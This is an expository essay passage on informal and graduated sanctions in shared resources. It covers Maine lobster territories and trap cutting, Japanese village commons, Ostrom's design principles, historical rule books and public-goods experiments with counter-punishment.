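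If the intruder stays, someone cuts his trap rope, which sinks, and he can no longer find the trap. Cardoso (2020), in *The lobster gangs of Maine in a changing fishery*, puts the price of a trap at about 100 dollars, so a man who loses twenty is out about 2,000 dollars, plus the value of whatever they would have caught. In her account, threats come first, then interference with the gear, and then cutting for those who persist, so the penalties form a full sanction ladder. Damage to boats goes beyond these steps and is much rarer.

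Lobster fishers also use gossip, slander and shunning. Brewer (2012), in *Revisiting Maine's lobster commons*, points out that these can have serious consequences in fishing villages, where people depend on one another economically. Such penalties probably work best within a harbour. Waring and Acheson report that people from neighbouring harbours have little friendly contact and often think badly of each other. An intruder from another harbour has few favours to lose among the people whose ground he has entered, and his own neighbours may admire him for it. Disputes between harbours therefore lack most of the intermediate penalties that Shasta ranchers relied on, and can pass quickly from a warning to the destruction of property.

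### Secrecy and the wrong suspect

The sanctioner has good reasons to stay anonymous. The Maine Legislature's statute *Molesting lobster gear* forbids people to lift another person's traps, lines or buoys or to molest them in any manner, with limited exceptions. Under that wording, even tying the two half hitches may be an offence. Victims of trap cutting also often retaliate, so anonymity offers some protection from *counter-punishment*, meaning harm done by a punished person to the one who punished them.

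In a small harbour, secrecy hides a sanctioner's name from the court but usually not from his neighbours. Acheson and Gardner describe fishers who spend their lives in a small area among people they know well, and who generally have a good idea who is responsible when there is trouble. This may be the best arrangement for graduated sanctions, because the victim knows roughly who objects to his traps and why, and the sanctioner knows that he can expect retaliation if he goes too far.

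A lobsterman who loses a trap may have a good idea who cut off the buoy, but he doesn't have proof, and sometimes the cutting wasn't meant as a penalty. In Fishermen's Voice's *Looking for Respect*, Leroy Bridges, a lobsterman from Deer Isle, complains about recreational boaters who get caught in lobster gear and cut off the buoys to free themselves. One woman phoned to tell him that all was well because she had his buoy. She could call him only because he writes his name and number on his buoys. If she had thrown it overboard, he would have been missing a trap without knowing why, and he might have suspected his rivals.

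Fishers act on such suspicions. National Fisherman's *Lobstermen's rules* describes three lobstermen who admitted sinking another man's boat in September 2016 because they thought he was hauling their gear. Some victims deliberately punish people they have no reason to suspect. According to Daily Kos' *Lobster Tales*, by the same lobsterman who described the hard knots, other fishers expect a victim of theft or damage to deal with it himself by cutting buoys in the affected area, including bystanders' buoys. The bystanders supposedly know who the thief is and will stop him to protect their own gear. Norman Wagoner put similar pressure on the Shasta ranchers, but he gave them a chance to act before anyone penalised them. The lobsterman who wrote *Lobster Tales* had never cut a buoy in 16 years, though he was fairly sure who was interfering with his traps.

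Even moderate people can be drawn into a feud when they don't know who harmed them. Suppose a man loses 20 traps and knows who took them. He cuts 10 of the culprit's traps, so his *retaliation ratio*, the harm done in reply divided by the harm received, is one half. If everyone after him responds at the same rate, the losses run 20, 10, 5 and soon stop. Now suppose he can't tell which of three men did it and cuts 10 traps from each. He is no harsher with any one of them, but he has destroyed 30 traps in response to losing 20, so his ratio is 1.5. At that rate, the next rounds destroy 45 traps and then about 67. At least two of the three men were innocent and now have their own reason to retaliate.

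### When a harbour defends its line

A gang can decide that an accepted boundary isn't worth defending. In *Spatial Strategies and Territoriality in the Maine Lobster Industry* (2005), Acheson and the economist Roy Gardner use game theory to model decisions to invade or defend a territorial line. They find that Nash equilibria, combinations of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only his own, explain three stages in the territorial system over the past century. The equilibrium shifted with technology, transport costs, ecological change, law enforcement and how well people could organise to attack or defend.

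In a simpler example with invented numbers, a boat that crosses the line can catch 12,000 dollars' worth more lobster in a season than it would at home, but burns an extra 2,000 dollars' worth of fuel. If nobody defends the ground, the boat gains 10,000 dollars. If the defenders cut 120 of its traps, worth 100 dollars each, it loses 2,000 dollars and would do better to stay at home. The defenders will cut the traps if the ground is worth more to them than the fuel, the lost sleep and the risk of prosecution. If both sides know that the defenders are willing to cut the traps and that the boat would then lose money, the line can last for years with hardly any traps cut.

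If the extra catch doubles to 24,000 dollars, the intruder still gains 10,000 dollars after losing 120 traps. The number of intruding boats matters as much as the size of the catch. If six boats cross together, each with the original extra catch of 12,000 dollars, and the defenders can still cut only 120 traps in total without getting caught, each boat loses 20 traps and gains 8,000 dollars.

Around 1960, fishers from upper Muscongus Bay began setting traps at the bay's mouth in autumn and winter, on ground that men from New Harbor and Round Pond were using. Years of trap cutting and hostility followed, but the newcomers kept coming and the area gradually became mixed ground. Waring and Acheson treat this as a case of territory taken by force. They also note that invasions often fail, and that whether a gang invades or defends depends on how good the fishing is, how easily it can watch the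 area and what it costs to get there.

Cardoso studied a more recent defeat in Frenchman Bay, where Bar Harbor fishers had long controlled the northern and western waters. She worked a season as a deckhand on a Bar Harbor boat and interviewed 15 captains from the region. From the late 1990s the fleet at the head of the bay grew to about 40 boats, compared with 23 in Bar Harbor. Many of the newcomers had entered through a student licence programme open to young people from outside the fishing families. They needed more ground than their small traditional area offered, and they had few other expenses and enough money to replace lost gear. One Bar Harbor captain told Cardoso that such a fisher "could get tuned up for 100 traps", meaning have 100 traps cut, and would simply buy 100 more. He said a loss like that would have hurt him when he was starting out.

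The sanction was the same as before, but years of good catches had made it easier to bear. The defenders, by contrast, were mostly in their forties and fifties with families to support, and a few said they feared losing their licences. Some moved their traps further out to sea, and others gave up ground that wasn't productive enough to fight over. Nine Bar Harbor captains mapped the bay for Cardoso but only two from the upper bay did, so this is largely the losing side's account of why it lost. One might expect that side to complain that the young have no respect, so the complaint is weaker evidence than the difference in fleet size, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

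The age of the Bar Harbor captains may have mattered for another reason. The whole harbour benefits when someone drives off an intruder, but the man who cuts the ropes runs the risk alone. Acheson and Gardner analyse the same difficulty for conservation rules. If an act costs one fisher c and produces a benefit b that spreads evenly over n fishers, he gains from doing it alone only if

b / n > c.

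If a night of cutting traps protected 11,500 dollars' worth of lobster for a harbour with 23 boats, the cutter's own share would be 500 dollars. He would leave the job to someone else if he valued the risk to his licence at more than that. Waring and Acheson report that small groups within a gang usually do the cutting. Older men of high standing often leave it to younger, "wilder" members, even though the older men get the better fishing spots. A harbour with few young men may therefore find it hard to defend its grounds, even when the group would gain from doing so.

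Defenders could also choose not to enforce the line. A Bar Harbor man recalled that, before the 1990s, nobody touched the traps one fisherman from the upper bay set on Cod Ledge, among Bar Harbor's best lobster grounds, because he was careful where he fished and everybody liked him.

Cutting is rarer far offshore. Beyond 12 nautical miles the local rules require at least 15 traps on each line, so a single cut destroys 1,500 dollars' worth of gear. Fishers told Cardoso that this made them wary of cutting anyone's line, since they could expect the same in return. Fear of retaliation is probably only part of the explanation. Offshore grounds have no long history of ownership, and captains from different harbours are used to sharing them, so there are fewer crossings to punish.

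### Three breakdowns

In July 2009 a lobsterman on Matinicus, an island in outer Penobscot Bay, shot another in the neck with a .22 pistol. Brown Political Review's *Surf and Turf* traces the shooting to a quarrel of several weeks over whether the gunman's son-in-law, a mainlander, could fish off the island. The state closed the surrounding waters for several days to prevent further retaliation. Boats were then sunk at Owls Head, on the mainland, and Bangor Daily News' *Man charged with trap cutting* (2009) reported on 12 August that police had made no arrests for the sinkings.

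Everyone on Matinicus knew where the island's waters were, but they disagreed about who counted as an islander, and both sides could cite the norm. Gangs favour people with relatives in the business, but some island gangs also insist that a member's family own land on the island. A father-in-law could see himself as defending a relative's rights while others saw an outsider moving in, and a warning to the relative would look to him like an attack on the family.

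The second breakdown, the trap war of 2016, was much larger. From early summer, fishers in Hancock County cut traps along the line between the state's lobster management zones B and C, which runs through Blue Hill Bay to Swan's Island (Trotter 2019). Mainebiz's *$350K lobster turf war being waged in Hancock County's waters* put the losses at more than 2,500 traps and well over 350,000 dollars. The head of the Marine Patrol, the state's fisheries police, called it the costliest loss of gear he had seen in 32 years. His officers thought up to 15 people might be involved, but nobody had been charged. The state offered a 15,000-dollar reward for information. The commissioner of marine resources, quoted by the trade site Saving Seafood, assigned extra patrols and threatened to close the area, but conceded that a closure could penalise people who had done nothing wrong.

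The same year, someone sank one lobsterman's boat three times in seven weeks, once on the night it returned to its mooring after repairs. Acheson, who had studied territorial disputes for 40 years, told a reporter in a story republished by Saving Seafood that he had never heard of such a case and considered it "very, very unusual and very serious". Sinkings are rare and often come out of disputes between harbours, but this owner blamed a personal grudge held by a younger man he had accused of interfering with his traps. If he was right, the sinkings were retaliation for that accusation. Even under harsh boundary sanctions, a fisher who keeps losing traps beyond a line can save the rest by moving them, but it's unclear what this owner could have done to stop the sinkings.

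Maine landed a record 132.5 million pounds of lobster in 2016, so scarcity can't explain the trap war. Acheson and Gardner's reasoning suggests why a boom might be just as dangerous as hard times, since rich grounds are worth more to invaders and defenders alike. Even so, low prices are a popular explanation for such outbreaks. An older Bangor Daily News report, *Violence flares in lobstermen's dispute*, describes a feud in Casco Bay when lobster was cheap and space was short, in which two men ended up in the harbour and someone brandished a gun. Prices were low again around 2009 because of the recession.

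Crowding fits the Hancock County case better. In Zone B the number of trap tags, a rough measure of traps in the water, rose 38 per cent between 1997 and 2018. *From the Crowe's Nest*, a January 2017 editorial in Fishermen's Voice, blamed recent trap cutting partly on the decline of other fisheries, which had pushed more people into lobstering. It also blamed the zones, whose rules had disrupted but not ended access to traditional grounds.

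A 1995 law created the zones and let licence holders vote on limits such as the number of traps. Officials drew the lines to match existing territories, but *Capturing the Commons* found that the formal lines caused a good deal of new conflict, and that the parties to boundary disputes artfully constructed "traditional" boundaries that gave them more of the good bottom. The rules also allow a fisher to place up to 49 per cent of his traps outside his own zone. A man from Zone C could therefore fish legally in Zone B while the people there considered him a trespasser. If one of them cut his rope and he cut one in return, both could believe they were enforcing a rule.

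The last difference was that nobody knew for certain who was cutting the trap lines. A zone line brings together fishers from many harbours, who don't know each other as members of one gang do. With 15 possible culprits and thousands of missing traps, a victim had little chance of retaliating against the right person. These cases can't show how often ordinary disputes break down, because newspapers don't report quarrels that end with a knot on a buoy.

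### What the state punishes

For a long time the law treated trap cutting as a minor matter. Justia's *2013 Maine Revised Statutes* gives the penalty as a civil fine of 100 to 500 dollars. Even the highest fine was less than the price of four traps, at the roughly 140 dollars a trap implied by the 2016 losses. The legislature has since made trap cutting a Class D crime, which can carry a jail sentence. The text in force in January 2025, reproduced in FindLaw's *Molesting lobster gear*, also requires courts to order anyone who cuts a trap line to pay the owner twice the replacement value of the lost traps. In a 2019 case in upper Penobscot Bay, National Fisherman calculated that restitution for 71 traps worth 3,692 dollars would be 7,384 dollars. The state had also suspended the two accused men's licences for three years.

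Double restitution is a weak deterrent when the police rarely catch anyone. In 2009 a Marine Patrol officer told the Associated Press, in a report carried by the Sun Journal, that there were only "a handful" of citations a year because it is hard to catch someone cutting a line at sea. If a cutter has a one in fifty chance of getting caught, restitution of 7,384 dollars amounts to an expected loss of about 150 dollars. If he earns 50,000 dollars a year from lobster, the expected loss from a three-year licence suspension is 3,000 dollars at the same odds. In 2009 a conviction also barred him from working as crew on anyone else's boat. This is consistent with what the Bar Harbor captains said worried them, which was losing their licences.

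Victims often don't help the police. Many can't name the culprit, and a man who reports a suspect may lose more traps. There is also a norm against reporting, much like the one against lawsuits in Shasta. Daily Kos' lobsterman thought the state's marine department was unfriendly to his trade and assumed that a victim would handle the matter himself. An intruder has another reason not to complain, because he would reveal where he had set his traps. Reporting does seem to increase when losses are large enough. In 2016 the commissioner said that his department had received numerous reports, though evidently none that identified anybody.

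The state's penalties in a territorial dispute fall almost entirely on the defenders, because cutting another fisher's ropes is an offence but crossing a gang's line with a licence is not. Stricter enforcement therefore makes defending a territory riskier and invading it no riskier, at least until the defenders find a lawful way to keep people out. Swans Island in 1984 and Monhegan in 1995 did so by persuading the state to turn their traditional grounds into special conservation zones. The islanders accepted much stricter limits on their own fishing, and in return state wardens kept out fishers from other harbours.

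## Common land and penalties that rise with each offence

Many groups that share a pasture, a forest or an irrigation canal have appointed their own guards and written down the penalties for offenders, whereas the Maine islanders came to rely on state wardens. Elinor Ostrom spent years comparing such *commons*, resources that a defined group uses together, to find out why some had lasted for centuries while others collapsed. She first looked for specific rules that the long-lasting commons shared but found none, so in *Governing the Commons* (1990) she proposed eight broader regularities, which she called design principles.

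The fifth principle is graduated sanctions. In a lasting commons, other users, or officials who answer to them, are likely to penalise people who break the rules according to the seriousness and context of the offence. Lasting commons also tend to follow other principles, such as having clear boundaries, guards who are accountable to the users, and rules that most users can help to change, so it is hard to tell how much graduated penalties help a commons last.

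Ostrom had not expected the fifth principle, graduated sanctions. In *Property Rights and Land Policies*, a 2009 volume edited by Ingram and Hong, she recalls that she had studied the police for 15 years and knew the deterrence condition from the economics of crime. In many commons, the first penalty was far too small to meet that condition.

She explains the small first penalty as a way of informing people. The offender learns that somebody noticed, and that the group still trusts him and wants only a token in return. He can infer that other offenders will be noticed too. The other users, many of whom comply only as long as they think most people do, learn that the rule is still in force. If an offence went unpunished, one user after another might stop complying.

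A heavy fine would show just as clearly that someone was watching, so the argument for starting with a low one must also depend on the harm a heavy fine would do to people who broke a rule by accident.

### Sake and apologies below Mount Fuji

In *Making the Commons Work* (1992), the political scientist Margaret McKean describes three Japanese villages that managed their common land in the traditional way until after the Second World War. Hirano, Nagaike and Yamanaka lie on poor volcanic soil north of Mount Fuji. McKean used the work of Japanese historians and interviewed old residents whose memories went back to the 1920s, including men who had guarded the land.

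The villagers cut thatch for their roofs, grass for their horses, and firewood. Fencing scattered mountain plots would have cost too much, so they relied on rules about who could take what, and when. Some land was open all year, with limits on the tools people could use and the trees they could fell. Other land stayed closed until the headman announced an opening day. In Hirano each household then sent one adult to the thatch reserve, and nobody could start cutting until the temple bell rang. The reserve closed again two days later.

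Young men whom McKean calls detectives patrolled the commons of Hirano and Nagaike on horseback every day. When they caught an intruder, they immediately took his tools, his horse and whatever he had cut. To get the horse and tools back, he had to apologise and pay a fine, usually a bottle or two of sake, which the detectives were free to drink. If the offence was larger or the apology unsatisfactory, the head of his household, his neighbourhood group or his temple priest had to apologise for him and offer a bigger fine, and the village very rarely needed to do more than this.

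If it did, the village could ostracise him in stages, first cutting off social contact and then, if he showed no remorse, economic dealings. He might have to wear unmatched socks or a bright waistband so that people remembered to shun him. Full ostracism cut his household off from the village water supply, irrigation and the common land, and after that the village could banish him.

At the first step, an intruder owed a bottle of sake and also lost his harvest. Even this did not always outweigh the material gain. If detectives caught half of all intruders, trespassers would still gain on average unless the sake was worth more than the harvest. If they caught three in four, sake worth a third of the harvest would be enough to remove that gain. In the weeks before opening day, impatient households broke into the closed reserves so often that the detectives collected more drink than they could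 finish and gave some away. This somewhat resembles the Haifa day-care centres, where parents seemed to treat the fine as a price, except that a household could not really buy early entry because the village kept the grass of anyone it caught.

In the three villages, McKean found only one offence against the commons that ended in ostracism. A village elder and former headman had cut fresh grass on a compulsory holiday, which did the land no harm. An apology would have settled the matter, but he argued that the rule didn't apply to him and rejected his relatives' attempts to mediate. The village shunned him, and he had to do all his trading in distant towns. It even withdrew help with fires and funerals, which ostracism normally left in place. When his house burned down, nobody came to put out the fire, and people said that village officials had started it. The ostracism lasted five or six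 years, and the family's reputation took four generations to recover.

By the end, the penalty bore no relation to the few armfuls of grass he had cut. The village was punishing his claim to be above the rules, and each refusal to apologise made that claim more serious. Escalating penalties gave offenders a strong reason to settle early, because an apology could stop the process at any stage. They also left the village with no moderate response to someone who sincerely thought he was in the right. People threw stones at his children, who had cut nothing, and any outsider who took pity on the family risked the same treatment.

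The villagers were more flexible when they thought an offender had a reason. One detective found thirty people, including the heads of leading households, cutting poles for their vegetable trellises in a closed reserve. The group thought the headman had set opening day too late to save their crop. The detectives were outnumbered and outranked, so they passed the case upwards, and the offenders had to donate to the village school.

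During the depression of the 1930s, almost everyone in Yamanaka took wood illegally, and almost everyone knew it. Witnesses kept quiet because they sympathised and expected the hardship to pass. The rules survived, although Ostrom's reasoning implies that so many unpunished offences should have undermined them. Perhaps they survived because the offenders limited what they took and the village could also use a much larger commons on the slopes of Mount Fuji. People who understand why a rule exists may be able to overlook many breaches and still believe the rule is in force.

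McKean warns that even a badly designed scheme might have worked in these villages because they were small and close-knit. Under the shogunate that ruled Japan until 1867, groups of five to ten households had been liable for one another's offences, which gave relatives and neighbours a strong reason to make a culprit apologise. In Nagaike, the smallest and most equal of the three villages, the detectives dealt with almost no offences by residents. Former guards spoke frankly to McKean about violations, but she thought loyal villagers had reason to hold back, and she was sceptical of evidence that everything had worked well.

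### Counting the cases

In *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) examined 77 cases from studies published since Ostrom's book. For each case they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully and whether each principle was present. Only 36 cases had enough information about both graduated sanctions and the outcome. Of the 17 successes, 13 had graduated sanctions, compared with 7 of the 19 failures. If sanctions and success were unrelated, a split this uneven would occur by chance about one time in fifty.

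Graduated sanctions were associated with success, but less strongly than monitoring was. Guards who were users or answered to the users were present in 27 of 29 successes and 1 of 9 failures. Four communities succeeded without graduated sanctions, and seven failed despite having them.

Even a stronger association could not isolate the effect of graduation, because a community without graduated sanctions might have had uniformly harsh ones, or none that anybody enforced. If most of the failures had no enforced sanctions, the figures would show only that some penalty is better than none. Cox and colleagues describe three forest communities in Maharashtra, India, that all had graduated penalties on paper. Only the one that strictly applied them managed its forest well.

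The principles also tend to occur together. A village that elects its guards and writes its own rules may also punish first offences lightly. Because so many entries were missing, the reviewers had to test each principle separately. Causation may also run in reverse. In a study of 95 community forests in India, forests with guards were in worse condition than those without. The study's conclusion was that villagers hired guards and imposed more fines because their forests were already in poor shape.

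Some communities hardly seem to need penalties. The review cites research on water management in the Nkayi district of Zimbabwe, where people preferred to negotiate a consensus. The village that managed its water best also stood out for its other joint activities and cheerful social occasions, so a penalty schedule would be a poor explanation for its success.

### Four centuries of rule books

Case studies usually cover a few decades at most. *Taking sanctioning seriously* (De Moor, Farjam and colleagues, 2021) covers much longer periods, using the written rules of 24 commons in the Netherlands, Spain and England. Some of the records span more than six hundred years, though most surviving rules of this kind date from after 1500. The Dutch rules came from books that also held the minutes of commoners' meetings, the Spanish ones from village ordinances, and the English ones from manorial court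 records. The researchers split each text into individual rules and noted whether each rule carried a penalty and, if so, what kind.

Some Dutch rules are clear examples of penalties that rise with each offence. In 1621 the commoners of Exel decided to count everyone's sheep once a year. Anyone with too many paid 6 *stuivers*, a small coin, for each extra sheep at the first offence and double at the second, with a further penalty for the third. At Coevorden a person who put unbranded animals on the common paid one *daalder*, and another if he had not had them branded within eight days. After a third warning he lost the animals. Under the 1806 rules of Raalterwoold, the fine for collecting manure was 2 gulden for a first offence, 6 for a second and 12 for each later one.

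Such rules were rare, as the main figures from De Moor and colleagues show:

| | Netherlands | Spain | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons studied | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Average lifespan in years | 332 | 242 | 154 |
| Average number of rule decisions per common | 369 | 184 | 66 |
| Share of decisions involving a penalty | 42% | 45% | 79% |
| Share of graduated penalties | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Share of differentiated penalties | 1% | 27% | 0% |

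*Differentiated* penalties varied with the circumstances or the offender. An offence might carry a higher penalty at night than by day, or for an official than for an ordinary commoner. At Raalterwoold, sworn members who failed to report illegal grazing owed four times the offender's fine.

De Moor and colleagues conclude that graduated penalties mattered much less than Ostrom had suggested. They also link the use of penalties to self-government. Dutch and Spanish commoners largely made their own rules, whereas in England the manorial court held this power, although commoners sat on its juries. People who had discussed a restriction and agreed to it may have needed less threat of punishment to follow it. The share of rules with penalties fell over the lives of the Dutch commons, while in England it rose until almost every rule had one.

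The second conclusion depends on how one counts. Dutch commoners made far more rules than English ones, so they made more rules with penalties even though a smaller share of their rules had them. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 155 decisions with penalties for each Dutch common, 83 for each Spanish one and 52 for each English one. The Dutch commons also lasted longer, but they still made slightly more of these decisions per year than the English ones. Self-governing commoners wrote many more rules without penalties, but they didn't write fewer penalties. England also differed from the other two countries in more than its courts, and seven commons are a small sample for a country.

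The finding on graduation is more robust, but the archives preserve only formal penalties. A guard who let a first offender off with a warning would have left no record, so a flat fine in the book may have been the second or third step in practice. Ostrom's definition is also broader, covering the context of an offence as well as its seriousness, so a higher fine for stealing at night arguably fits it. On that reading, more than a quarter of the Spanish penalties might support her principle.

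The records establish that a commons could last for centuries without writing graduated penalties into its rules. They can't show whether such penalties would have helped, because the researchers chose long-lived commons and had no short-lived ones for comparison. The researchers give 180 years as the minimum lifespan, though the English average in their own figures is well below that.

### Strict and graduated penalties in the laboratory

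In *Graduated sanctioning, endogenous institutions and sustainable cooperation in common-pool resources*, van Klingeren and Buskens (2024) compared graduated and strict punishment in an experimental game where players shared a resource. Each player gained by taking more, but if everyone did so, the resource ran down and they all lost. Players could punish one another, and under the graduated version, the severity of a punishment depended on how often the offender had misbehaved before. The experimenters imposed the type of punishment on some groups and let others choose it.

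Graduated punishment sustained cooperation better than strict punishment in the long term. The experimenters also expected groups to cooperate more under a system they had chosen themselves, but the results only partly supported this.

This experiment is the best evidence that graduation itself has an effect, since it compared graduated penalties with another working system of penalties. It matters that the conditions were imposed, because groups that choose leniency may be more cooperative to begin with. Why graduation helped is less clear. Sparing people who slipped by accident is probably only part of the explanation, because players who take too much in such a game usually do so deliberately, although some may misunderstand the rules at first. The result would also fit Ostrom's idea that a light first penalty shows the offender that the group still trusts him. The experiment provides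 little evidence about the most severe penalties used in real communities, because laboratory players can't be cut off from water or shamed for four generations.

### When the guard makes mistakes

A small model shows how much honest mistakes can matter. Many households share a pasture, and one that puts out too many sheep gains G = 10 coins that season. The guard reports a guilty household with probability p = 0.5. He also miscounts, and reports an innocent one with probability e = 0.05, or one season in twenty. Most households always keep to the limit, but a few calculate and will cheat whenever they expect to gain. If every reported household pays a fine F, cheating does not pay when

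(p − e) × F > G.

The formula includes e because a household can be fined even if it complies, so cheating raises its risk of a fine only by the difference between the two probabilities. With these numbers, a fine of 23 coins is just enough to stop all cheating, but it also costs each innocent household an average of 1.15 coins a season.

Suppose the commoners now waive the fine for any household with no report in the previous ten seasons. An innocent household that is wrongly reported then pays only if it was also wrongly reported in those ten seasons, and there is about a 40 per cent chance that it was. Its average cost falls to 0.46 coins. A household with a report on its record still faces the full fine, so it complies. But a calculating household with a clean record cheats until the guard first reports it, which takes two seasons on average. It then complies until its record is clean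 again, which takes about 13 seasons because a mistaken report can restart the ten-season count. It therefore cheats in roughly two seasons out of fifteen.

Whether the waiver is worthwhile depends on how many households calculate. Suppose a season of cheating does 30 coins' worth of damage to everyone else, and the commoners mind a coin wrongly taken from an innocent household as much as a coin of damage. The waiver then saves each innocent household 0.69 coins a season, but for each household that calculates, it costs the others 3.9 coins. It is therefore the better policy if fewer than about 15 per cent of households calculate. If the guard never accused the innocent, they would pay nothing under the flat fine, and the waiver would only let calculating households cheat some of the time without being fined.

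How long the commoners remember an offence matters a good deal. If they forgot a report after one season, a calculating household would cheat in about two seasons out of three. Graduated penalties therefore suit places like Hirano, where the same families stayed for generations and everyone knew who had apologised for what. They suit a pasture with a changing population much less well, unless somebody keeps a register and newcomers can't escape their record by leaving and coming back under another name.

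The model assumes that the guard is honest, that every household can pay its fines, and that nobody takes revenge on the guard for a report. It also assumes that a household's behaviour depends only on its own fines, which excludes Ostrom's villagers who comply because others do. If one unpunished offence tempts several neighbours to follow, the waiver does more harm, and the commoners would do better to replace it with a small, visible penalty such as the bottle of sake.

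Better monitoring can achieve much the same effect without leniency. If the guard caught nine cheats in ten, a flat fine of 12 coins would stop all cheating, and an innocent household would lose 0.6 coins a season, about half as much as before. Letting users write the rules probably works differently, by reducing the number of people who calculate whether cheating pays. When McKean asked villagers why a rule existed, they always explained how it protected the land or kept things fair, and people who think that way need less deterring.

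Graduated penalties seem most useful where guards can't easily tell an offence from an accident and most users mean to comply. A group can also make offences easier to recognise. On an open commons, someone had to inspect what each person had cut and with what tools. In 1939, after its land on Mount Fuji had become less productive, Yamanaka turned part of its commons into a closed reserve, where anyone found inside before opening day was plainly breaking the rules.

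## Laboratory games in which the punished can strike back

A villager whose horse a guard has taken, or a lobsterman whose ropes someone has cut, may take revenge on whoever punished him. Researchers who study real disputes can seldom count how often this happens, because they mostly hear about the quarrels that escalated. Economists have therefore designed laboratory games that allow revenge, where they can record every penalty and every response.

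Most of these experiments use the *public goods game*. Four players each get 20 units of play money, which the experimenter later exchanges for cash, and decide without conferring how many to put into a common account. The experimenter multiplies the total by 1.6 and divides it equally, so every unit in the account pays 0.4 to each player. A player who contributes c when the whole group contributes C ends the round with

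20 − c + 0.4 × C.

If all four contribute everything, each ends with 32 units, and if nobody contributes, each keeps 20. But a player loses 0.6 units for every unit he contributes. If he keeps his 20 while the other three contribute all of theirs, he ends with 44 and they end with 24 each. Economists call him a *free rider*. When players can't punish free riders, contributions typically start at about half of what people have and decline from round to round.

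Players can now punish one another by paying 1 unit for every 3 they take away. The free rider gained 12 units by keeping his money. If another player spends 5 units to punish him, he loses 15 and would have done better to contribute. She ends the round with 19 units and he ends with 29, while the two onlookers still have 24 each. If he contributes in the next round, the onlookers will gain as much as she does, though they paid nothing to punish him.

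If the free rider can retaliate, the woman who punished him may end up far worse off. Suppose he spends 5 units to take 15 from her, which leaves him with 24 and her with 4. He now has as much as the onlookers, while she has the least in the group and is the only one who enforced the norm.

In an early experiment by the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000), players did not learn who had punished them, so they could only guess whom to retaliate against. Groups that kept the same members contributed an average of 17 of their 20 units when they could punish and 7.5 when they could not, so it seemed that a small group could police itself.

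### Adding the reply

In *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, Nikiforakis (2008) gave punished players one chance to retaliate. They did so about a quarter of the time. Cooperation broke down, and the groups earned less than groups that could not punish.

The first version of the study, Nikiforakis (2004), *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games*, describes sessions with 84 students at Royal Holloway, University of London. In groups that stayed together for ten rounds, players punished one another 91 times, and the targets retaliated against 30 per cent of these punishments. About 41 per cent of the counter-punishments were harsher than the original punishment, and another 44 per cent matched it. In groups that the experimenter reshuffled every round, targets retaliated against 25 per cent of 136 punishments, and only 13 per cent of their counter-punishments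 were harsher.

Most punishments went unanswered, but the possibility of retaliation alone reduced cooperation considerably. Players punished less often than those in Fehr and Gächter's experiment, although there was more free riding to punish. Their punishments were also less effective. In the groups that stayed together, only 30 per cent of targets raised their contribution afterwards, compared with 89 per cent in the earlier experiment. Contributions averaged 8.4 units and fell to 2.7 in the last round. In a control session where players could not retaliate, contributions averaged 14.8 units overall and 12.5 in the last round, though only three groups took part.

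Nikiforakis suggests that targets could see how half-hearted the cooperators were and expected cooperation to collapse anyway. In one group, three members contributed everything in most rounds and the fourth never gave more than 13 units. None of the three punished him much, and from the seventh round they cut their own contributions. In another group, a single player spent most of his money punishing the others but failed to raise their contributions. These are two of six groups, so they illustrate the explanation but don't test it.

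The design also left the punisher unusually exposed, because the target could retaliate and nobody else could step in. Kamei and Putterman varied this in *In Broad Daylight*. When players knew only who had punished them, and could punish only those people in return, the extra stage harmed cooperation. When everyone could see who had punished whom, in past rounds as well as the current one, and could punish anybody, contributions and earnings were higher than in groups where nobody could respond to a punishment. Players who retaliated against a justified punishment, or who punished cooperators, now risked punishment from onlookers. In most of the other versions, extra information and extra chances to punish did no harm, so revenge seems most destructive when it is private between two people.

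### Feuds that can last for thirty rounds

In *Altruistic punishment and the threat of feuds*, Nikiforakis and Engelmann (2011) let players keep punishing each other within a round for as long as anyone wanted to, instead of allowing only a single reply. In one version, players also kept the same identification numbers throughout, so a grudge could carry over from one round to the next. Players saw the danger of feuds and mostly avoided them, largely by punishing free riders much less. Their cooperation and earnings gradually fell behind those of groups in which nobody could avenge a punishment. A group that looks peaceful from outside may therefore have stopped enforcing its norm.

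That experiment lasted only ten rounds, which may be too few for the benefits of punishment to exceed its cost. People spend money on punishment early, but the benefits come later, once free riders have learned to contribute. *In the long-run we are all dead* (Engelmann and Nikiforakis 2012; journal version 2015) therefore used 30 rounds, with 120 students at the University of Melbourne. Ten groups of four could not punish. In another ten groups, members could punish once a round and got new identification numbers each round, so those they punished could not take revenge. Members of the last ten groups kept their numbers and could punish, retaliate and retaliate again.

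| Average per player and round | No punishment | Punishment without revenge | Punishment with revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, all rounds | 5.17 | 13.54 | 12.63 |
| Units spent on punishing, rounds 1–15 | none | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Units spent on punishing, rounds 16–30 | none | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Earnings, rounds 1–15 | 23.53 | 23.55 | 23.45 |
| Earnings, rounds 16–30 | 22.67 | 27.69 | 24.34 |

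When punished players could not retaliate, contributions rose, there was less and less to punish, and in the second half players earned 5 units a round more than those in games without punishment. When they could retaliate, contributions were about as high, but punishment hardly declined. Each unit spent on punishment also took 3 units from the target, and in the second half punishment destroyed 3.2 units per player per round. The extra contributions were worth about 4.8 units, and the remaining gain of 1.7 units was too small, and varied too much between groups, to distinguish from chance.

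Two of the ten groups did most of the heavy punishing, in feuds that lasted many rounds. The average therefore describes few groups well. Most enforced the norm at moderate cost, while a few spent a large part of their gains from cooperation. With only ten groups, one feud more or less could have changed the comparison considerably.

Contributions also held up much better here than in the study with a single reply, even though players had more opportunities for revenge. Judging by Kamei and Putterman's result, this was probably because all four players in Melbourne saw every punishment and any of them could step in. The students could also see one another's contributions exactly and had only three people to watch. Engelmann and Nikiforakis think the poor results under such favourable conditions may help explain why real groups so often leave punishment to a few people, such as the police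 or the head of a department.

Waiting before punishing may reduce the risk of a feud. Rockenbach and Wolff (2019) studied a game in which players carried their money over from round to round, so punishing someone also destroyed money he could have contributed later. Groups in which cooperators punished free riders straight away fell into cycles of retaliation, while groups whose members waited grew richer. This may be partly because a delay gives free riders time to improve without being punished, although patient members may also have been easier to get along with in other ways.

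### When players disagree about the norm

The four players in these games are all in the same position, so everyone can see what an equal share would be. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite an experiment, *Normative Conflict and Feuds* (Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening, 2012), as evidence that punishing free riders costs more when people disagree about the norm. Such disagreement arises easily when some people gain more from cooperation than others.

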